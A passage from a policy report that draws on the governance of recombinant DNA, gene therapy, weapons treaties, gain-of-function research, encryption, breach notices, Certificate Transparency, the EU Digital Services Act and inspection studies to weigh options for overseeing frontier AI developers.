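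Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, adopted its own rules for recombinant DNA research. On the evening that NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on the research. A citizens' review board then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules that the city council would accept. The ordinance of February 1977 went further than the NIH guidelines by requiring a biohazards committee and regular inspections, and it also applied to private companies. It did not stop Cambridge from later becoming a centre of the biotechnology industry, though Harvard and MIT probably had more to do with the industry's arrival.

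### Jesse Gelsinger and the missing reports

In 1990, NIH extended its guidelines to gene transfer, the experimental treatment of patients with new genes. Researchers had to immediately report to NIH every serious adverse event, such as a death or an unplanned hospital stay, whether or not the treatment seemed to have caused it. NIH would then make the information public.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disorder, which he controlled with diet and drugs. On 13 September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused his liver with a disabled adenovirus (a type of virus that often causes colds) carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. He died four days later of a massive immune reaction, the first death that doctors attributed directly to gene transfer.

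The Pennsylvania team reported the death at once. NIH then asked everyone running trials with adenoviruses for their safety data and learned of 691 serious adverse events. Researchers had previously reported only 39 of them to NIH, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, a news digest from February 2000. Anyone relying on NIH's public record would therefore have seen about one event in 18. A month later NIH raised the total to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*.

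Patterson testified that most of the events came from the patients' underlying diseases, from other drugs such as chemotherapy, or from known side effects such as fever, so these figures do not mean that researchers had hidden hundreds of deaths from gene transfer. Most had also been reported to the FDA, which regulates drugs and had to keep the reports confidential, and many investigators said they thought that was enough, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity. But other researchers and prospective volunteers could not read the FDA's files. NIH did not know, for example, that a cancer trial elsewhere had stopped in June 1999 after three of its first six patients died. The patients had been terminally ill, so the cause of the deaths was unclear, which is a reason to compare such cases across trials.

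The bioethicist LeRoy Walters blamed the poor reporting on RAC's loss of authority. Until October 1997 no novel gene transfer trial under the guidelines could go ahead without RAC's approval. After that, the committee could only discuss such trials, and Walters told the Senate that researchers had stopped taking it seriously. Patterson replied that the duty to report had never depended on RAC's power to approve. She was right about the rule, but a working group set up after the death thought the change had probably signalled that the committee's recommendations did not matter (NIH, *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research*, 2000). Nobody compared reporting rates before and after 1997, so the dispute remains open. Checking was weak in any case. NIH sent investigators reminder letters, and the FDA, short of staff, had relied on scientists' written reports instead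 of visiting the Pennsylvania trial.

The FDA already had the power to halt any gene transfer trial, whoever paid for it, but it lacked the facts it needed to use that power in this case. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* recounts that the researchers did not immediately tell the FDA that earlier volunteers had suffered liver toxicity severe enough for the trial's protocol to require a halt. They also did not promptly report that monkeys given much higher doses of the virus had suffered liver failure, and that some had died. Gelsinger should not have received the infusion, because his liver function that day was below the required minimum. James Wilson, the trial's sponsor, had founded a company that helped to pay for the research, and he and his family held 30% of its shares.

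The FDA inspected the Pennsylvania institute several times after the death and closed all its trials in January 2000. The agencies later increased inspections and, in 2004, opened a shared database for reports. An AI regulator would be in the FDA's position before September 1999 if it could halt a developer but learned of failures only from that developer.

### Two treaties, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Since 1987 members have also sent each other annual declarations about matters such as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. These declarations are a political commitment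 that the treaty does not require, and nobody is assigned to check them. About 70 of some 165 members sent one in 2011, and a little more than half do now.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Expected each year, but many members send none | Required by the treaty |
| Routine inspection | None | Weapons sites and industrial plants |
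| Inspection on suspicion | None, though the Security Council may investigate | Any member may demand one at short notice |
| Permanent staff | Four | About 500 |

The Soviet Union helped to draft the biological weapons treaty and ratified it in 1975. Five Soviet scientists had joined the consensus on safe research at Asilomar. But before ratifying the treaty, the Soviet government had begun a secret programme to make better weapons using the new genetic techniques, and it expanded the programme afterwards until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the Soviet veto on the Security Council made a complaint there pointless. The government also left the weapons programme out of the annual declarations it sent from 1987. Western governments learned the programme's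 scale only from defectors, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Inspections under the chemical weapons treaty have achieved more. By 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in total, but they could not make members declare everything. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, yet UN and treaty investigators later found that its forces had used sarin in 2017. No member is known to have demanded an inspection of another member it suspected of violating the treaty.

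Inspectors explain at most part of the difference between the chemical and biological treaties. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which it makes in plants that inspectors can find, whereas a laboratory can regrow a stock of bacteria from a single vial, so weighing stocks, as nuclear safeguards do, would not work. Laboratories that make vaccines or study defences also handle the same organisms as a weapons programme. States also concluded the chemical treaty at a better time, just after the Cold War, and had help from a chemical industry that wanted inspections it could accept. When negotiators produced a draft inspection system for biology in 2001, the United States rejected it, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing defence and commercial secrets. This resembles the trade-off between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman found in other arms agreements.

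The Soviet Union, a founding member, broke the treaty for its first 17 years, and the declarations did not reveal this. Inspections might have failed too, as they did in Iraq, but the Soviet Union would at least have had to hide a very large programme from people looking for it.

Frontier AI is more like chemistry while a company is training a model in a large data centre, and more like biology once the weights exist.

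### The H5N1 papers

Publishing research can be dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The natural virus rarely passed from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The teams, both funded by the NIH, argued that knowing which mutations mattered would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in poultry.

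In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the results without the details needed to repeat them. It had no power to order this. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year. Officials found no workable way to give the missing details only to those who needed them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. The board then reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he submitted his paper to the journal. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

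The board became involved only after the viruses existed and other scientists had heard the results. NIH could have set conditions when it awarded the grants. AI developers may face a similar choice if a test shows that a model gives real help with a pathogen, because a detailed public account of the test could show others how to get that help. A confidential report to an authority would avoid this risk, provided the authority has people who can judge the report and a lawful way to warn others.

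### American rules in 2026

The H5N1 dispute led the US government to adopt a series of review policies. The government also paused funding for some influenza and coronavirus experiments from 2014 to 2017. An executive order in May 2025 called for stricter rules, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines had passed without them. The new policy came out in July 2026.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work likely to make a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, with serious consequences for society. Examples include making it spread more easily or resist treatment. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a virologist's commentary that welcomes the ban, thinks it covers experiments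 like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The process for other proposals has several steps:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the work is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and the institution certifies the answer.
2. If it might, the scientist and a local committee write a risk assessment and a plan for keeping the work within bounds.
3. A single independent body reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation. The funding agency decides.
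4. If the work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours.

A scientist who fails to report can lose funding for up to five years. Agencies must review all the written statements, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of those that deny any risk. If it picks them at random, at least three in four false denials will go unaudited, though the agency may catch some first. That is still far more checking than NIH gave adverse event reports in 1999.

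The policy has the same main gap as the 1976 guidelines, in that a company with no federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. The policy acknowledges that stopping such research at every American institution would take a new statute. Purely computational work, including the design of new organisms, is mostly exempt until somebody plans to make the organism. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports the opposite worry, that the ban will stop research needed to prepare for outbreaks. The policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, although NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the period as 120. Research already flagged as risky stays paused until the guidance is issued. NIH is also replacing its old guidelines, and its *Request for Comment*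 (2026), issued in August, proposes one policy for all biohazards, with lighter rules for low-risk work.

US select-agent rules bind private laboratories. Congress first regulated transfers of dangerous pathogens in 1996, after a man with no legitimate need for plague bacteria obtained them by post. It extended the rules to possession after anthrax letters killed five people in 2001. A laboratory that wants to hold any of about 60 listed agents and toxins must register, accept inspections, keep an inventory and report any loss or release. The FBI vets everyone with access. Violations can bring fines or prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes this programme as a partial exception in a country with no general biosafety law backed by legal penalties.

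Even this stricter system has missed serious failures. In 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground had shipped as dead. Dugway had been making the same mistake for about a decade, and nearly 200 laboratories had received its material. A list of pathogens is also little help with an organism that nobody has made yet. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the new funding policy therefore considers what an experiment might produce as well as which pathogen it uses. A compute threshold for AI can miss new dangers in the same way as a list.

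Control over made-to-order DNA is weaker. Companies that synthesise it can compare each order with known pathogens and check who the customer is, and many do so voluntarily. A 2024 federal framework required institutions with federal research money to buy only from companies that screen, so this rule too depended on grants. The executive order of May 2025 directed the White House to revise or replace it. Voluntary screening has been uneven. In an FBI-approved test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that some screening software had missed AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins, and that updated software caught most of them.

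### What Asilomar can support

People who would leave AI mainly to its developers can cite Asilomar in support. Researchers noticed a possible danger before anyone was hurt, said so publicly, paused their work and wrote sensible precautions. Vermeer reports that the conference and the pause are widely regarded as a success. People who want outside control point out that NIH then made its funding conditional on the precautions and Cambridge threatened a ban. Issues in Science and Technology concludes that self-policing by scientists has never been enough.

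The second reading fits the history better, but the pause worked for a while with no penalty for breaking it. Conditions were unusually favourable because few laboratories had mastered the technique, their leaders knew each other, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they compete for customers and investors, and they have no NIH grants that could be withheld.

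Scientific norms were less effective in the case of He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher who announced in 2018 that he had created the first babies with edited genes. Scientists had publicly warned against doing this, and Chinese rules forbade it. Several colleagues knew of the project and did not stop it. The children had already been born when a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Asilomar is also weak evidence that any approach reduces risk, because recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than its inventors feared, and looser rules would probably not have led to disaster either. The history better supports the idea that a regulator can start cautiously and relax its rules as it learns, but that depends on good reporting. NIH loosened its review of gene transfer in 1995 and again in 1997, citing a reassuring safety record. After Gelsinger's death, it learned that researchers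 had not sent it most of the serious events from adenovirus trials over the previous seven years. Many of those events may have come after 1997, and a fuller record might not have changed the decision, but NIH could not tell how much was missing.

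## The internet: open standards, breach notices and public logs

Unlike the inventors of recombinant DNA, who were alarmed by it before it had hurt anyone, the internet's designers were not worried about their technology, and governments mostly let them write their own rules. Companies, engineers and legislators had to deal with the consequences later. Their efforts include some unusually well-tested disclosure schemes and one clear failure of government control.

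### How engineers came to set the rules

The US Defense Department paid for the early research behind the internet. In 1974 two engineers published the details of what became TCP/IP, the rules that let separate networks exchange data. Others circulated their ideas in documents called Requests for Comments, which anyone could read and criticise. Since 1986 the main forum for internet standards has been the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has no formal members and does not decide by vote. A working group adopts a design when its chair judges that there is "rough consensus". Nobody has to follow an IETF standard, but a network that departs from the basic ones cannot exchange data with the rest.

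The American government funded this work, bought early versions of the technology and left the technical decisions to the researchers. In 1995 it handed the main network to private companies. The IETF once refused an American request to build wiretap access into its standards. Vermeer thinks the early internet might be the best case for governance led by the private sector.

Holding back was easier because nobody saw an overt threat to human safety or national security in the network. The early protocols were also designed for a small community whose members trusted each other, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program to count the machines online. It compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. The courts punished Morris, but the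 weaknesses remained, and they were very hard to remove by the time the internet was commercial.

Vermeer doubts anyone can say whether tighter government control would have produced a better internet. Either way, the case for governing frontier AI as the internet was governed is weaker, because researchers have warned of serious danger from AI since long before it was a large industry.

### The attempt to control encryption

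The US government did try to control encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies feared that foreign targets would use it to hide their communications, so the government classed encryption products as munitions. A company needed approval to export them, and could generally get it only if the encryption was weak or the product reserved a spare key for the authorities.

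In the mid-1990s an exportable web browser typically used a 40-bit key, which allows 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher found the right one in eight days by trying keys on idle computers. The domestic version used 128-bit keys, and the same search would have taken 2<sup>88</sup> times as long.

Strong encryption spread abroad anyway. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. The federal government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters also printed the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption. In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the drawbacks, and the government had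 lifted most of the export controls by 2000.

Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though motivated users, whom the agencies worried about most, could still get it. American companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Many systems kept the weak "export-grade" option long after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force modern browsers to use it.

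Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that relies heavily on controlling software or model weights. This is persuasive for weights that a developer has already published, but less so for weights it still holds. The knowledge that encryption controls failed to contain was mostly public already. An encryption method can also fit on a few printed pages, and any good programmer can rewrite it, whereas a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to reproduce.

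### Breach notices

California's breach-notification law took effect in July 2003. It requires a business to tell residents promptly when it discovers that an outsider has obtained their personal data, such as names with card numbers. Every other state had passed a similar law by 2018. The law that applies depends on where the customer lives, so a shop in Oregon must follow Californian law when it loses a Californian's data. Legislators hoped that people who were warned would freeze their credit or close accounts, and that companies would improve their security to avoid having to send warnings.

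Counting breaches is a poor test of these laws, because companies had kept many breaches quiet and the reported number rises as soon as they must disclose them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, counted complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission instead. They had figures for 50 states over 16 half-year periods, or 800 observations, and fitted a model of this form:

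complaints = β × law + controls + state effect + period effect + error.

Here "law" is 1 if the state has a breach law in force in that period and 0 if it doesn't. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as California and North Dakota, and the period effect accounts for national trends. The controls include income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. β measures how complaints changed in states that adopted a law, compared with states that had none at the time. Romanosky and colleagues estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%.

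The comparison would be misleading if states had passed laws because identity theft was already rising there, but the researchers found no sign that states with high rates acted sooner. Chance seems to have mattered a good deal, and one of the California bill's sponsors credited its passage partly to a spelling error.

The study's data are weaker than its design, because many victims never complain, and in one survey 56% didn't know how the thief had got their details. An earlier version of the study found no significant effect, and the reduction appeared only after the researchers added data up to 2009. Romanosky explained this in a post that Dissent (2010) shared in *Recommended*, on a website about breaches.

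Later studies conflict on whether breach notification laws reduce breaches. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in misuse of the data afterwards. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports significantly fewer breaches at firms subject to the laws. Those firms were also more likely to appoint executives with computing expertise and to fix weak controls.

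*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) treats the laws as sets of different duties, which may explain part of the disagreement. Kesari compared each state with a weighted average of other states that had similar trends before the law changed.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected, or a right for them to sue | Down about 3–5% |
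| Duty to notify a state regulator | Down about 10% |
| Duty to notify even if the data were encrypted | Down about 10% |
| Duty to notify even if the firm judges the risk to be low | Up about 5% |

The increase in the last row might mean that people stop reading warnings when they get too many, or that a letter about a breach prompts them to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored. These studies support a small benefit from warning consumers and perhaps a larger one from telling an authority, which can investigate and recover damages. California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. A further duty to warn the public would probably achieve less than breach notices do. Breach notices go to identifiable people who can protect themselves, for example by closing an account, which would not help someone at risk from a stolen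 frontier model.

### A deadline for fixing flaws

Software makers get warnings too, from researchers who find security flaws in their products. Publishing a flaw alerts attackers as well as users, but keeping it secret lets the maker ignore it. After the Morris worm, the Defense Department funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now called CERT/CC, to coordinate responses to such problems. Researchers complained that makers left reports unanswered for months, and some published flaws at once to force a repair. Most now follow a compromise:

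1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker.
2. The maker has a fixed time to repair it. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.
3. The maker releases a repair, and the finder publishes the details, often after giving users time to install it.
4. If the deadline passes without a repair, the finder publishes anyway.

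The threat of disclosure seems to speed up fixes. In 2010 the economist Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated that disclosure made a maker about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. Project Zero's figures have no comparison group, and other things may also have sped up the fixes.

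This happened without any government licensing software. Someone who finds a flaw can cause the software's maker real trouble on a known date, and the maker can usually reproduce the flaw and fix it. Users still have to install the fix. In 2017, thieves stole data on 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax through a flaw whose fix had been available for about two months before they got in.

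Parts of this would transfer to AI. An outside researcher who finds a way past a model's restrictions could give the developer 90 days to block it. But the developer may not know how to remove the underlying behaviour, and it cannot repair copies of the weights that others have downloaded.

### How Certificate Transparency works

When somebody visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that the site belongs to the bank. It does this with a certificate, a file that links the site's name to an encryption key and that a company called a certificate authority has digitally signed. Each browser comes with a list of authorities it trusts. Any of them can issue a certificate for almost any site, so one careless authority can put all web users at risk.

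In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed in July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about and told the public nothing. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. This came to light in late August because Google's Chrome browser had a built-in list of the authorities Google used and warned an Iranian user about the false certificate. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September.

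Few sites could protect themselves as Google had. Google engineers therefore designed Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published as an experimental standard in 2013. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several public logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, a promise to add the entry within a set time, usually a day.
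3. The authority puts the receipts in the finished certificate.
4. The browser looks for receipts from enough approved logs, and refuses the connection if they are missing.
5. Programs called monitors read the logs continuously. If one finds a certificate that a site's owner never asked for, the owner can demand its cancellation and complain to the browser makers.

Anyone can check that a log's operator has not removed or altered old entries. The log's software computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, then computes a new fingerprint from each pair of fingerprints, and repeats this until one remains. Altering or removing an old entry would change the final fingerprint. Checking that a certificate is in a log of *n* entries takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* fingerprints, so 30 are enough for a log of a billion entries.

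In September 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, one of the biggest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec called it an internal test and reported 23 such certificates. Google searched the logs and found more within minutes, and Symantec eventually admitted to thousands of improper test certificates, most for names that nobody had registered. Google then made Symantec log every certificate it issued. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, used the logs to find another batch of improper certificates.

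Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop accepting Symantec's certificates, and Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions. Symantec protested that Google had exaggerated the problem, but sold its certificate business in 2017. By late 2018 Chrome rejected every certificate from Symantec's old system. That year Chrome and Apple's Safari also began to require log receipts for new certificates from all authorities.

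The logs don't prevent a false certificate from being issued, and someone has to read them. From February 2024, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a popular public service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025 because its monitoring had failed to alert it. Chrome, Firefox and Safari had never trusted Fina, which limited the danger.

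### Risk reports under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess each year what risks their services create, reduce those risks, pay for an independent annual audit, publish a searchable archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. As a last resort, it can ask for a court order to suspend a service temporarily, so the Act includes some institutional control as well as transparency.

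By early December 2026 the Commission had announced 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*.

| Company | Fine | Main failings |
|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading "blue checkmarks", a poor advertising archive and obstructed access for researchers |
| Temu, May 2026 | €200 million | An inadequate risk assessment |
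| AliExpress, July 2026 | €550 million | Failure to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods |

Two of the fines punished poor disclosure. X's procedures created so many obstacles for researchers that they undermined studies of risks across the EU, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

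A company can also report a risk and do too little about it. Meta named fraudulent advertising as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments of Facebook and Instagram, but the Commission preliminarily found that the risk stayed largely the same, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Meta rejects the finding and says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025. The reports still gave the Commission evidence that Meta had known of the problem.

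The Commission can also pressure a company into changing its service without fining it. In November 2026 Meta accepted binding commitments to put its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, where users had needed 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. This came 31 months after formal proceedings began. It is too early to say whether the Act has reduced harm, because the record so far is mostly investigations and promises.

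### Who could exclude an AI developer?

Certificate Transparency has the best record of these schemes because it combined public disclosure with browser makers' power to reject certificates. The logs let outsiders find Symantec's mistakes, and browser makers could then reject its certificates, which made them worthless. Without the logs, browser makers would have had to rely largely on Symantec's own account. If browsers had kept accepting the certificates, Symantec would have been somewhat embarrassed and perhaps carried on. Browser makers are private companies, but they exercised institutional control as this report defines it.

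Nobody holds quite the same position over AI developers. Cloud companies and chip suppliers come closest, since a developer needs computing power even for internal use. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in the developers that rent their machines, and Google also trains frontier models. A cloud company that cut off a developer would lose a very large customer. App stores can remove an app, but developers also sell directly to businesses over the internet. Large buyers, including governments, can refuse to purchase a model, but that wouldn't prevent theft or accidents before its release. A government could require any of these companies to act, but it would need much the same legal authority as it would to license developers.

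Browser makers had conflicts of interest too. Google was both a victim of false certificates and the owner of Chrome, and it later ran a certificate authority itself. But browser makers had an easier problem, because a site's owner knows whether it asked for a certificate, and a browser can check for a receipt in a fraction of a second. There is no comparable test for whether a frontier model is safe. A public log could record narrower facts, such as whether an outside evaluator had tested a particular version of a model, and a cloud company could refuse to run versions missing from the log. That would make it harder to skip the tests or quietly change the model afterwards, but its value would depend on the quality of the tests.

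## What field studies of disclosure and inspection have measured

Economists could estimate the effect of breach-notification laws because American states adopted them at different times. Researchers could make similar estimates for pollution, restaurant hygiene, heart surgery and workplace accidents, where harm is common and the rules differ between places or take effect on a known date. In a few studies, they assigned auditors or inspections at random. None of this work concerns AI, but it is the best evidence on how organisations respond when someone publishes their failures or sends an inspector.

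### Publishing results to the people affected

In the late 1990s the US government began requiring water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Large suppliers had to mail it to every customer, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that suppliers that had to mail reports cut their violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households can't switch water suppliers, so the pressure probably came from local politics or from managers' wish to avoid embarrassment. The study's main weakness is that large suppliers may have been improving for other reasons. Suppliers also collect their own water samples, so some of the drop in violations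 could come from changes in how they sampled rather than from cleaner water.

Restaurant grades used to be the standard example of successful disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began to make restaurants display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with better data and found no such effect. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had occurred in southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so admissions there would have fallen anyway. The original method also produced the same apparent effect in neighbouring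 counties that had not changed their grading.

Grades can also fail to distinguish between restaurants. Ho found in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that inspectors in San Diego gave nearly every restaurant an A.

Report cards for surgeons seem to have done harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart-bypass patients for each surgeon or hospital, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. After publication, bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients, sicker patients had worse outcomes, and costs rose. A surgeon can see risks that the statistical adjustment misses, so turning away a difficult patient was an easy way to protect a score. The study covers only the first few years,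 and patients might have gained later as they learned to choose better surgeons. An AI developer could similarly protect its published results by running easier tests.

### Reductions on paper

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release. In *Pollution as News*, James Hamilton (1995) found that the companies named in the first figures lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the figures came out in 1989. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

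It is hard to tell how much of that fall the inventory caused, because factories everywhere had to start reporting at once, which left no comparison group. Part of the fall may not be real, since factories mostly estimate their releases and can change how they do so. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors for a dozen chemicals. Large reported reductions did not always match what the monitors measured, and the reported figures for lead and nitric acid had digit patterns that suggested inaccurate reporting.

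Once a factory's use of a chemical falls below a set amount, it no longer has to report that chemical, so its remaining emissions are missing from the record. Bennear (2008) estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* that this could account for as much as 40% of the apparent decline in emissions in Massachusetts. A compute threshold for AI could have the same effect if a developer kept a model just below it and stopped reporting.

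### Inspections chosen by lottery

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so the workplaces they visit tend to have more accidents than others, and a simple comparison would make inspections look harmful. Some American regulators choose part of their inspections by lottery, which avoids this bias. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used a lottery in California. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the same researchers' later study of a lottery run by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) used a cutoff above which a federal inspection became much more likely.

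| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect of inspection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California lottery | 409 inspected workplaces and 409 similar ones | Injury rate down 9.4%, cost of injuries down 26% | The researchers had to choose the comparison group themselves |
| Federal lottery, 2001–2010 | 13,251 hazardous workplaces, some chosen and some not | Serious injuries down 4% | The result narrowly missed statistical significance |
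| Federal cutoff | Workplaces on either side of the cutoff | 1.6 fewer injury cases per 100 full-time workers | It describes only workplaces near the cutoff |

The California result is less certain than the word "randomized" suggests. The researchers had no list of the workplaces not selected by the lottery, so they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region. The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates its causal evidence as "moderate". The confidence interval for the fall in injuries is also wide, from about 2% to 18%.

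The federal trial had a proper comparison group and found a smaller effect. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a result at least that large about 7% of the time. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that each inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries over four years. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or $4,250 per injury prevented. Neither lottery study found that inspections hurt sales or employment. Inspections most likely reduce injuries modestly and don't cost much.

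Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2023), in *Randomized Regulation*, tested in Kenya whether publicly displaying inspection results adds to the effect of inspections. They divided all 1,348 health facilities in three counties into 273 local markets and randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. The first group kept the old, infrequent checks, while the second got regular inspections backed by warnings and closures. In the third, inspected facilities also had to display a letter grade. Inspections raised scores on a patient-safety checklist by 0.49 standard deviations, and the displayed grades made no further difference. Patients may already have been able to see much of what the checklist covered, such as whether a needle was new. The trial did not measure infections or deaths, and no group had grades without inspections.

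### One press release and 210 inspections

American workplaces reacted much more strongly to publicity. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. It did not tell employers about the cutoff. A workplace fined $39,000 was therefore much like one fined $41,000, except that the second was more likely to appear in the local newspaper.

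Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others in the same sector within five kilometres. OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Later inspections near workplaces just above the cutoff found 0.40 fewer violations on average than those near workplaces just below it. Dividing the difference in violations by the difference in publicity gives the effect of an actual press release:

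0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection.

With publicity, violations were 73% below the average of 2.3 without it. The estimate is imprecise, even with a sample of 9,761 later inspections. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error in Johnson's appendix, runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end is larger than the 2.3 average. Injuries also fell.

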